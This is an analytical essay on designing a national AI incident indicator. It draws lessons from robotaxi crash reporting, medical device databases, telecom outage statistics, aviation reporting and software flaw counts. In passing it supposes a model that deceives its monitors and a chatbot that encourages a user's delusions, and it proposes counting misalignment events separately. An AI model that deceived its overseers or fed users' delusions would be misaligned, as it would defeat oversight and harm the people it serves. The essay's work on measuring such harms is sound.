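The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes since 2021. Its current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), cover two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all of the driving in at least some conditions. Level 2 systems steer and control the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

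The reporting duty falls on the manufacturers and operators named in the order, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). A crash is reportable only if it happened on a publicly accessible road and the system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, the data would miss crashes in which the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

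| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital for treatment | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An air bag deployed | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within 5 days | Not reportable |
| Damage probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | Not reportable |
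| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | Not reportable |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The reporting deadline starts on the day the company receives notice of the crash. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. The company therefore can't postpone a report by investigating whether its software was at fault. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, most deadlines depend on a likely link between the system and the harm. Penalties can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

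NHTSA publishes the individual reports every month. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. California, by contrast, exempts its reports on frontier AI from public records requests altogether.

The crash data are officially published on a regular schedule, using a stated method, and they record harm that companies know or have heard about. But they count crashes that involve automation, whether or not automation caused them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles in *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They judged that the automated vehicle was the main contributor in 52 crashes and may have been in another 25. The automated vehicle was standing still in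 429 of the crashes. Most of the crashes would therefore not count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition, which requires the AI system to have led to the harm.

### The 2025 amendment and the current totals

Before June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency extended this to five days because the one-day deadline required companies to keep staff available at weekends, even though the agency often began its own follow-up several days later.

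Other changes affect the totals more. Companies no longer have to report very minor damage when another vehicle hits theirs, or Level 2 crashes that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. When several companies are responsible for the same vehicle, usually only one of them now has to report. All three changes would reduce the number of reports even if the roads were no safer, so totals from before and after the amendment are not directly comparable. NHTSA keeps the older data in a separate archive.

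Espeland (2026), of NHTSA, counted 1,493 unique crashes involving automated driving systems from July 2021 to June 2025. To estimate how much paperwork the order will create in the coming years, NHTSA projects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year, plus 3,704 reports a year on Level 2 systems. The projected 5,425 crashes are about 15 times the yearly average over the first four years, despite the narrower rules.

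Growth in driving could explain much of this. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024. According to Waymo, the total had reached 271.3 million by June 2026, so the company drove more than four-fifths of those miles after 2024.

The number of reports also depends on how much each company knows. A car that automatically transmits data after a crash can alert its manufacturer within minutes. The maker of a simpler car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the assistance system was on. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone. In a summary report, the agency concluded that the overall number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric".

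### From crash reports to a rate per mile

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers from 2021 to 2024, using NHTSA's reports for Waymo and police records for the human drivers. The two sources have different reporting thresholds. A robotaxi company had to report a scratched bumper, but a human driver would rarely call the police about one.

To make the two comparable, they read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They included doubtful cases, which makes the result less favourable to Waymo. Most of the original records dropped out along the way:

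| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports on highly automated vehicles | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use | 736 |
| Crashes that a person would, or might, report to police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo vehicles without a human driver | 64 |

The rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven:

- Waymo: 64 crashes ÷ 50 million miles = 1.28 per million miles
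- Human drivers: 901,525 crashes ÷ 222 billion miles = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes with injuries, it was 81% lower. The overall difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

The result applies only to Waymo. Its former competitor Cruise had 41 crashes of the same severity without a human driver, compared with Waymo's 64, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate Cruise's crash rate because it had not published the mileage they needed. If Cruise's cars had driven a tenth as far as Waymo's, for example, their crash rate would have been more than six times as high.

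### Which human drivers?

Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers more miles and gives similar results. Through June 2026, it reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. But its estimates for human drivers are much higher than those of Teoh and colleagues, especially in San Francisco:

| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
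|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Waymo's figures are higher partly because Waymo adjusts for crashes not reported to the police, using an NHTSA estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the Phoenix rate of 1.33 by 0.68, the reported share, gives 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's figure. The same adjustment accounts for nearly all of the difference in Los Angeles.

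In San Francisco, however, it raises the rate only to about 1.9. Geography probably explains much of the remaining difference. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, because official mileage figures are reported for that area. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Waymo's method better shows whether its cars are safer than human drivers on the same streets, but its statistical model is harder for outsiders to check. Waymo has fewer injury crashes than human drivers under either baseline. In San Francisco, the reduction is 76% according to Teoh and colleagues and 90% according to Waymo.

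Comparing robotaxis with the average driver is also disputed, because the human figures include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A robotaxi can therefore beat the average while driving worse than a sober, attentive person. Teoh and colleagues defend the average as a legitimate comparison because it reflects how people actually drive, but they caution that beating it doesn't make a robotaxi "safe".

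Injury rates also favour robotaxis because the cars often drive empty. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, nobody was in the car. Sending an empty car to collect a customer has a real benefit, because there is no one inside to injure, but this doesn't show that the car drives more carefully. If robotaxis add many empty trips, the extra traffic could cancel out some of the benefit.

### Who supplies the mileage?

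Both comparisons rely on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Only a very large error would reverse the result, because Waymo would match the human rate only if it had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million. But a company with a worse record has little reason to publish its mileage, so the companies that outsiders can evaluate may be safer than the rest.

Tesla, whose safety record is less settled, calculates its own collision rate, and the result is disputed. The company advertises that its "Full Self-Driving" software, which requires a driver's supervision, has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post by a critic of the company, argues that Tesla's methods understate crashes and that collisions have recently grown faster than miles. The post also reports that city driving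 rose from 36% to 42% of the software's miles within a year. City streets are harder to drive than motorways, so this shift could worsen the overall rate even if the software was as safe as before on each kind of road. Outsiders would need mileage by type of road to tell whether the software had become less safe or was just driving more in cities.

Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, also complains that crash data without mileage are of limited use, although it says this while arguing that the crash-reporting order is burdensome. IIHS (2026) points out that the order is the only national requirement of its kind.

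In May 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It describes the order as a way to find defects early rather than to compare companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates a particular company. It also declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Leaving out mileage is reasonable for an investigator, who needs to know quickly that a car has hit a cyclist and can ask about mileage later. But it means the public has an official count of crashes and no official crash rate.

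### Medical devices: millions of reports and no denominator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public database of medical device problems, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. MAUDE therefore includes many near misses, which NHTSA leaves out. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA receives more than two million reports a year.

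Some of these devices contain AI, such as software that looks for strokes in brain scans. The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised, so researchers can search MAUDE for reports about them. But a report about an AI-enabled device may concern a problem unrelated to its AI, such as a broken cable.

Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*. They reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices:

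| Did AI contribute? | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly | 108 | 25% |
| Not enough information to tell | 148 | 34% |
| Apparently not | 173 | 40% |

The number of AI-related reports in this sample could therefore be as high as 256 or well below 108. More reports of the same quality would not narrow this range, because they would also lack information about the cause. To know whether software missed a tumour, for example, a reviewer might need the scan, the software's output and the later diagnosis, and a short account of the event seldom includes all three.

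In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that the FDA's reporting system was insufficient for assessing the safety of AI devices. They examined reports linked to about 950 devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. One reason is that the system focuses on individual malfunctions, while AI can fail gradually. If a hospital's patients become older than those in the software's training data, the software may become less accurate without any single event that a nurse would think to report.

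The FDA warns that its medical device reports can't be used to calculate how often a problem occurs or to compare devices. Nobody has to report how many times hospitals use a device, so a device with more reports may just be more widely used. Many problems also go unreported, and several people may report the same one.

### Telecom outages: counting the hours lost

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, counts incidents and measures their severity. Telecom companies report major outages to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA for an annual report. ENISA's figures cover the whole EU and don't identify the companies or countries involved, so authorities can add embarrassing failures to the public total without revealing whose they were.

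ENISA's thresholds for these summaries combine duration with the share of users affected. An outage of just over an hour qualified if it affected more than 15% of a service's users in a country, as did one of more than eight hours if it affected more than 1%. National authorities could therefore agree on which incidents to include without debating whether each one was serious.

ENISA also adds up the "user hours" lost, which is the number of users affected multiplied by the length of the outage. If 100,000 people lose their phone service for three hours, the loss is 300,000 user hours. *Telecom Security Incidents 2021* (ENISA, 2022) shows why this matters:

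| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 170 | 168 |
| User hours lost | 841 million | 5,106 million |
| Average per incident | 4.9 million | 30.4 million |

There were slightly fewer incidents in 2021 than in 2020, but six times as many user hours were lost. ENISA attributed the increase mainly to one incident that affected users across the EU and that three countries reported separately. A single extreme event can therefore greatly change the total user hours lost, and the incident count included this event more than once. Publishing both numbers lets readers notice such problems.

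User hours work for telecom outages, and would work for chatbot outages, because every affected user loses the same thing, access to the service. They would not help much if a chatbot stayed online and gave dangerous medical advice, because a ten-minute conversation can do more damage than a ten-hour one. Even for telecoms, user hours don't fully measure harm, since an hour without a phone is much worse for somebody who needs an ambulance than for somebody who is asleep.

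### Why more aviation reports can be good news

Pilots and air traffic controllers often know about mistakes that nobody else noticed. If a pilot descends to the wrong altitude and corrects it before another aircraft comes near, there is no damage to investigate. The pilot has useful information, but admitting the mistake could lead to a fine or a suspended licence.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it and removes names before sharing reports. The FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it normally waives the penalty if the person reported within ten days, acted inadvertently and meets other conditions. The protection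 doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others now file around 100,000 reports a year.

In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory for aviation staff but confidential and largely free from punishment. Reports to Danish air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year of the new system, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international working group on aviation safety.

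Danish airspace can't have become 60 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase in reports must have come from better reporting. If a newspaper had presented the increase as a rise in danger, the obvious response would have been to restore the old rules, and the authorities would have lost hundreds of warnings.

Reports can also rise because safety has worsened, for example when an airline cuts its training and its pilots make more mistakes. Aviation can distinguish this from more thorough reporting because it counts accidents separately, which are hard to hide, and keeps good records of flights and passenger miles. If reports rise while accidents per flight fall, staff are probably reporting more of what goes wrong. If both rise, flying has probably become more dangerous. But accidents are rare, so their rate may take years to show a change.

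Immunity for pilots who admit mistakes protects individuals, and it would be harder to justify for an AI company. A pilot gains little else by reporting, while a company that could avoid penalties by filing a report might spend less on preventing incidents. Protecting an engineer who reports that a model deceived its monitors would be a closer equivalent.

### Software flaws: when AI raises the count by finding more

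AI can also increase the number of recorded failures by detecting problems that already existed. Companies and researchers record software security flaws in public databases so that users know what to fix. By mid-November 2026, they had recorded more than 100,000 flaws that year, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, which can search code much faster than people can.

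A flaw found in 2026 may have been in the software for ten years. Finding it doesn't make the software less safe, and lets the developer fix it. Publishing the flaw can also help attackers, at least until users install the fix, so the effect on safety depends partly on how quickly users install it.

Recorded flaws doubled between 2025 and 2026, mostly because detection improved. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, which suggests that the extra flaws are not unusually dangerous. If the share was 1.4% in both years, the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 to about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026.

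The same could happen with AI incidents if companies used AI to search their chat records for harmful advice that no user had reported.

### Which of these features does general-purpose AI lack?

| Count | What makes it useful | Main weakness | Equivalent for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-vehicle crashes | Visible events, named reporters, public data | Mileage is voluntary | Named reporters for the most capable models, but little public data |
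| Medical device reports | Includes malfunctions that could cause harm | Often unclear whether AI contributed | Databases have the same problem with causes |
| EU telecom outages | Common thresholds and a measure of severity | One event can dominate the total | No common unit of harm |
| Aviation safety reports | Protection for people who report mistakes | Reports alone can't show a trend in risk | Some protection for employees, but no system on this scale |
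| Software flaws | A separate figure for flaws that attackers exploit | Better detection raises the total | No separate official count of harm |

General-purpose AI already has some of these features. California and the EU have specified which developers must report and what kinds of events they must report, and there are few enough developers for a regulator to know them all. But it mostly lacks events that outsiders can see. A crash leaves a damaged car, and NHTSA can check a company's reports against police records, news stories and drivers' complaints, while harm from a chatbot's bad advice may leave no such evidence.

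Exposure is an easier problem to solve. AI companies know how many conversations their systems hold, just as Waymo knows how far its cars drive, but nobody requires them to publish the figures in a standard form. The total alone would also be too crude a measure, because a chatbot that mostly writes birthday messages has fewer chances to cause harm than one that mostly answers questions about medicines, even if they hold the same number of conversations. Robotaxi data have a milder version of this problem. A mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb, and researchers already disagree about how to adjust for that.

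There is also no equivalent of the police records that let Teoh and colleagues compare robotaxis with human drivers. If a chatbot's medical advice harmed three people per million conversations, a health ministry deciding whether to discourage its use would need to know how many people came to harm after asking a pharmacist, searching the web or not seeking advice at all. No agency collects that information.

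## What would a credible national AI incident indicator require?

A credible indicator would need a fixed definition of an incident, mandatory reporting of serious harm, figures on how much people use AI, and an estimate of how many incidents go unreported. No country has all of these for AI. Sidhu and colleagues list open problems at each stage, from defining incidents to analysing them. To publish a yearly figure, a government would have to settle several of these problems, at least provisionally.

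### One fault or 2,000 incidents?

The OECD's definition of an incident is a good starting point because it requires harm, but it doesn't specify what unit to count, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. If a fault in benefits software used by 40 local councils wrongly stops payments to 2,000 families, the total could be 1, 40 or 2,000, depending on whether the indicator counts faults, councils or families.

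A national indicator could count AI incidents the way road statistics count crashes. A crash is one crash however many people it injures, and two crashes on different days count separately even if the same brake defect caused both. Similarly, an AI incident could be defined as harm from one system, at one organisation, on one occasion. If the same fault caused software at 40 councils to stop payments to 2,000 families in total during a single monthly run, there would be 40 incidents. Officials would also give each record a fault number and note how many people or families the incident harmed, so they could publish all three figures: 40 incidents, one fault and 2,000 families.

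The rule works less well for a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions over three months. Officials could count one incident per person in such cases. Any such rule is partly arbitrary, but the trend will still be informative if the rule stays the same.

### Which incidents should companies have to report?

The scope of compulsory reporting is another open problem. The EU requires reports of serious incidents only. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal from the research centre CSET, proposes that companies report all incidents and near misses. A broad duty would catch small harms that add up to a serious one, but would make more work for companies and the authority that reads the reports.

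A severity threshold with two triggers could capture most of the benefit. The first would be severe harm to anyone, such as a death, a hospital stay, a wrongful arrest or a financial loss above a fixed sum. The second would be any fault that harms more than 1,000 people, even slightly. The benefits fault would meet the second even if each family soon got its money back. The reporting deadline should start when the company hears of the harm, as it does for American crash reports.

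Companies rarely know everything about an incident at first, so the reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose has them mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. The template also defines an incident's end, which the European Commission's template leaves unclear, as the moment the system returned to normal functioning.

Dixon and Frase want to make it compulsory to report near misses, such as a self-driving car running a stop sign at an empty junction. They argue that near misses differ from incidents only in their outcome and can reveal what prevented the harm. They would keep reporting voluntary for hazards, which are unsafe conditions that have not yet led to an event.

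Their argument is persuasive for cars, but nobody has settled what counts as a near miss for a chatbot. Under a literal reading, a company could have to report every dangerous answer that no one followed. Voluntary reports, with the same kind of protection for people who file them as in aviation, would give engineers much of the same information. The government should publish these reports separately, so that the main total doesn't depend on how broadly each company interprets "near miss".

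The indicator also needs severity classes. The OECD's reporting framework has five: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Dixon and Frase instead list seven factors:

- whether anyone can undo the harm;
- how acute it was;
- whether it fell disproportionately on one group;
- how many people it affected;
- how long it lasted;
- how often it occurred;
- whether people could challenge the system's output or opt out.

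They leave it to others to combine the factors into a rating, which is difficult because the factors can conflict. For example, a wrongful arrest may last two days, while a wrong credit score may last five years. For a yearly table, concrete classes such as "death", "hospital admission" and "loss of liberty" are easier to apply consistently. Psychological harm will still be hard to classify. A suicide attempt would clearly qualify as serious, but months of dependence on a chatbot might not.

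Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether every organisation should classify incidents by severity in the same way. They also point out that when a company first reports an incident, it may not know how many people were harmed or whether the damage is repairable. The authority should therefore assign the final severity class itself, after the follow-up report.

### What should a report contain?

The OECD has published a common format that countries could adopt. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from two incident collections, a portal for product recalls and a scheme for classifying AI systems. They kept 29. Ten of these appear in at least three of the four sources, and the other 19 add details that the authors considered essential. Only seven are mandatory:

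- a title;
- a description of the incident;
- how the AI system relates to it, for example as a direct cause or a contributing factor;
- information about the person or organisation submitting the report;
- supporting material;
- severity;
- the type of harm.

The OECD makes the date, the country and the name of the AI system optional in incident reports, so a report could meet its minimum without the information a statistician needs to assign it to a year or country. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more criteria mandatory. A national indicator would need at least the date, the country, the system's name and the number of people harmed.

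Dixon and Frase propose nine components for AI incident reports: the type of event, the type of harm, its mechanism, severity, technical information, context, the people and organisations involved, the response, and the ethical impact. These include details of causes and circumstances, such as which safeguards were already in place and whether the people harmed were users of the system.

| What an indicator needs | OECD framework | Dixon and Frase |
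|---|---|---|
| Date | First known occurrence, optional | Start and end |
| Place | Country, optional | City, state and country |
| Severity | Five classes, mandatory | Seven factors, no overall rating |
| Number of people harmed | Optional | One of the severity factors |
| Near misses | Included under hazards | A separate type of event |
| Technical detail | Mostly optional questions | System cards, model cards and datasheets |
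| Amount of use | Breadth of deployment, optional | None found |

Neither proposal would produce an incident rate. The OECD's "breadth of deployment" comes closest, but it has only four main levels, from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries. Two chatbots could both be classed as in widespread use even if one holds 100 times as many conversations as the other.

The technical documents that Dixon and Frase ask for would help investigators, but a small clinic that uses a chatbot doesn't have them. The developer could file them once for each version of a model, and the clinic would then only have to name the version.

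### Who should supply the exposure data?

Developers know how many requests their models handle, but often not what the requests are for. A developer that sells access to thousands of businesses may not know which of them give medical advice. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI developers and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered downstream attribution, which means tracing an output back to the AI system that produced it. There is still no settled way for companies to share responsibility for monitoring when each has only part of the information.

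One solution is to split the reporting between developers and deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Developers would report total use by broad purpose, such as health, law or programming. Larger deployers would report in units that suit their sector, such as scans read, benefit decisions made or miles driven. The government would publish only sector totals, so that competitors couldn't work out a company's sales.

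Surveys could fill some of the remaining gaps. For example, Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of American adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI tools for mental health support at least once a week.

Sorting conversations by purpose raises a privacy problem, since someone or something has to read them. Sidhu and colleagues list the balance between monitoring and privacy as unresolved. Exposure figures are a relatively easy case because the government needs only totals, so a company could sort conversations automatically on its own systems and send no text.

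### How many incidents does nobody report?

Even a strict law will miss some incidents, so the government should estimate how many. One method is capture-recapture, which biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. If few fish in the second catch have marks, the lake must hold many more than the biologists have caught. Epidemiologists use the same idea to correct disease rates for missed cases, and it could work with two lists of AI incidents.

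Suppose companies report 300 serious incidents in a year. Hospitals, police forces and ombudsmen separately record 200, and 60 incidents are on both lists. The companies therefore reported 60 of the 200 incidents that public bodies found, or 30%. If they also reported 30% of all other incidents, their 300 reports represent a total of 1,000:

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

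The two lists contain 440 separate incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 of the estimated 1,000 are on neither. The estimated total depends on only 60 matches, so its 95% range is roughly 800 to 1,200, accounting for chance alone.

The method assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. Two lists drawn from the same news violate this assumption. Suppose 1,000 incidents occur and newspapers cover 400 of them. One database records 300 of the 400, and another independently records 200. Three-quarters of the second database's incidents, or 150, will also be in the first. The estimate is then 300 × 200 ÷ 150 = 400, which covers only the incidents in the news and omits the other 600.

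The well-known databases have this problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository both rely mainly on news and trade media. Mengesha and colleagues think the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably share many sources. Pairing any two of these databases would make the estimated total too low.

Severity can have the same effect. A death is more likely than a broken wrist to appear in both company reports and public records, so the lists overlap too much. Statisticians can reduce this bias by estimating deaths and injuries separately.

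The estimate can also be too high if the law sends each incident to only one regulator, because the lists will then hardly overlap. With 20 shared incidents instead of 60, the estimate would be 3,000. The EU's rules could cause this, because deaths linked to medical software go to the medical device regulator instead of the AI authority.

Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If officials fail to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents as matches, the estimate rises to 1,500. They need dates, places and system names to match records, which is another reason to make those fields compulsory. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the data fields in AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database are structured differently, which would make automatic matching harder.

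The second list should therefore come from sources that don't depend on companies or newspapers. These could include hospital records, complaints to ombudsmen and reports from the public, which CSET has proposed collecting alongside compulsory and voluntary reports from organisations. Dixon and Frase suggest a shorter form for citizens, covering what happened, which AI system was involved and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues note that there has been little work on helping people without technical knowledge to report incidents. Many won't know which AI system harmed them, or that one was involved at all.

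An annual audit could find some of these cases. Auditors could take a random sample of hospital complaints or benefit appeals and check whether AI contributed. If they found 10 unreported AI incidents in a sample of 1,000 appeals, out of 50,000 in total, about 500 such incidents would be missing from the reports.

### Asking people whether AI harmed them

Governments already run a similar check on crime figures by surveying people about crimes they have experienced, including those they never reported to the police. A survey on AI incidents could work the same way.

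Suppose a country has 50 million adults and surveys 20,000 of them. If 100 respondents lost money to a caller who imitated a relative's voice, that is 0.5% of the sample, or about 250,000 people nationally. If 10 of the 100 told the police or their bank, the reporting probability is about 10%.

Such a survey can't be used to check the number of serious incidents, because they are too rare. If 1,000 serious incidents harmed one adult each, a sample of 20,000 would include 0.4 victims on average. One respondent who wrongly blamed AI for an injury would add 2,500 people to the national estimate.

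Surveys are therefore best for common harms such as scams, sexual deepfakes and mistaken account bans. The questions should describe events, since people may not know whether AI was involved. "Did a caller imitate someone you know?" is easier to answer than "Did AI defraud you?" Surveys will still miss victims who don't know they were harmed and victims who have died.

### Revisions and an independent publisher

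Late reports will change past totals, so the government needs a revision policy. It could publish a provisional figure six months after the end of each year, revise it a year later and then treat it as final. It should keep the earlier versions public so readers can see how much the first figure usually changes.

Changes of definition are harder to handle. Sidhu and colleagues ask how categories can stay meaningful as technology changes without being revised so often that years can't be compared. They give the example of a classification by technical method that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and would now put most incidents under "other". Classifying incidents by harm should last longer, because an injury such as a broken leg can be recorded the same way whatever software caused it.

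When the counting rules have to change, officials can count one year under both the old and new rules. Suppose that year has 400 incidents under the old rules and 500 under the new ones, and the next year has 550 under the new rules. The increase is 10%, from 500 to 550. Comparing 550 with 400 would overstate it as 38%.

The indicator's credibility also depends on who publishes it. Like a ministry that promotes AI, a regulator may have a stake in the figure, since a high total could help it win a larger budget. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and discusses how systems run by regulators differ from those run by other government agencies. For AI, the regulator could collect the reports and a national statistical office could publish the figures on a date fixed in advance.

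This arrangement would also help with the open question of what incident reports are for. A regulator may want just enough information to decide whether to investigate, while a statistician needs the same few fields from everybody. A short compulsory form would give the statistician those fields, and the regulator could request more when a case looked serious. Dixon and Frase also recommend an independent agency to investigate major AI incidents, modelled on the American board that investigates transport accidents. Its findings could correct the original reports, for example by showing that a fault had harmed more people than the company knew.

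### A sample annual table

The table below shows a possible yearly release for an invented country. It uses the 440 recorded incidents and the estimated total of 1,000 from the example above.

| Sector | Recorded serious incidents | Use during the year | Recorded rate | Estimated share reported | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 120 | 40 million scans and consultations | 3 per million | 60% | 5 per million |
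| Road transport | 90 | 300 million miles | 0.3 per million | 90% | 0.33 per million |
| Benefits and policing | 80 | 20 million decisions | 4 per million | 40% | 10 per million |
| General chatbots | 50 | 2 billion conversations | 25 per billion | 50% | 50 per billion |
| Fraud using AI | 100 | Unknown | Not available | 25% | Not available |
| **All sectors** | **440** | No common unit | Not available | **44%** | Not available |
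| Misalignment events (separate line) | 35, of which 8 are also in the total | Unknown | Not available | Unknown | Not available |

The table gives no overall rate, but readers can follow each sector over time. If recorded healthcare incidents rose from 120 to 150 the next year, and the estimated share of incidents reported rose from 60% to 75%, the estimated total would still be 200, so the 30 extra recorded incidents would reflect better reporting.

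A real release should give ranges for the estimates, especially in small sectors, where a few matches can change the result a lot. It could combine several years of data for those sectors and add a second table breaking down the 440 incidents by severity.

Misalignment needs its own line because many cases harm nobody, and adding them to the total would mix harm with warning signs. The 35 events could be split into, say, 12 that investigators confirmed from records and 23 that they only suspect. To confirm a case, investigators need the logs and other records that Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep. The share of cases that get reported is unknown because the developer is often the only source, which leaves no second list for comparison. The government could publish results from a fixed set of misalignment tests next to the misalignment count, clearly labeled as such.

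### Would companies report honestly?

Small firms may object to the cost. If 200,000 firms use AI and there are 1,000 serious incidents a year, at most one firm in 200 would have to report each year, assuming one report per incident. The form could be short. The larger cost is monitoring, because a firm has to notice harm before it can report it. The law could put most of that burden on developers and large deployers, and require small firms to report only serious harm that they learn about. Some incidents at small firms would then go unreported, but the audits could be used to estimate roughly how many.

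Fear of liability is a more serious obstacle, because a victim may be able to use the report in court. The law could bar courts from treating the report as an admission of fault but still let victims obtain the underlying logs and medical records. Victims would lose little, because those records would usually be better evidence than a company's hurried first account.

Legal protection won't persuade a company to report incidents if it only wants to look safe. If customers prefer products with few reported incidents, the most honest company may lose business to a competitor that hides its failures. The independent list can help detect this. Suppose public bodies record 50 serious incidents involving one company's systems, and the company reported only 10 of them. Its reporting rate is 20%, compared with 30% for companies overall, which gives the regulator a reason to inspect it. Penalties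 should apply to the failure to report, so that a company gains nothing by hiding an incident it could have disclosed safely. Comparing reports with the list works only for harms that leave evidence outside the company. For internal misalignment, the regulator would have to rely on inspections and employees who speak up.

### Rankings and harms that nobody can count

A government that reports incidents honestly also risks looking worse abroad, since the AGILE Index penalizes countries for recorded incidents. A statistical office can't prevent others from misusing its figures, but rankings already use counts based on press reports, which are a poorer basis for comparison. If the office publishes each count with an estimate of the share of incidents that get reported, anyone who ranks countries can at least adjust for differences in reporting.

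Some harms are too diffuse for any incident count to capture. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody can afford to bring a claim, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. A national incident count could fall while such harm grew.

The best response is to measure such harms in other ways. A regulator could compare how often lenders refuse similar applicants from different postcodes, without identifying any single incident. Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are very common or too private for people to report. They recommend giving no estimate where even experts can't narrow the plausible range to within a factor of 100. The yearly release should list these harms as unmeasured, so that readers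 don't mistake the total for all the harm AI causes.

### What could a government publish within a year?

A government could start without new legislation by combining the serious cases its regulators already hold. Officials would agree on a definition, search the regulators' files for incidents involving AI and remove duplicates. In the UK, a government department could pilot an incident database, as Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* proposed. The first total would be low and would mostly cover sectors with established reporting, such as transport and medical devices. It could still qualify as an official indicator if the government published it every year with its method and counted only harm that had occurred.

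The table shows what would be feasible in a country with typical regulators and no general law on AI incidents. Existing powers vary, so some countries could do more without new legislation.

| Part of the indicator | Within a year | With new law |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and unit of count | Publish both, with worked examples | Write them into reporting duties |
| Incident reports | Combine regulators' files and open voluntary forms | Compulsory reports of serious incidents in every sector |
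| Near misses | Voluntary reports | Legal protection for people who report |
| Exposure | Survey data and figures that companies volunteer | Compulsory figures on use, by purpose |
| Missed cases | A trial estimate in one sector and new questions in an existing survey | Power to match confidential records across agencies |
| Misalignment | Results of government tests | A duty to keep logs and report cases without harm |
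| Publication | An experimental yearly total | A guaranteed release by an independent office |

The EU is further along because it already requires reporting. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports on high-risk systems and on general-purpose models go to different bodies, and nobody has a mandate to combine them. The EU therefore mainly needs to require exposure data and a published total that combines both sets of reports.

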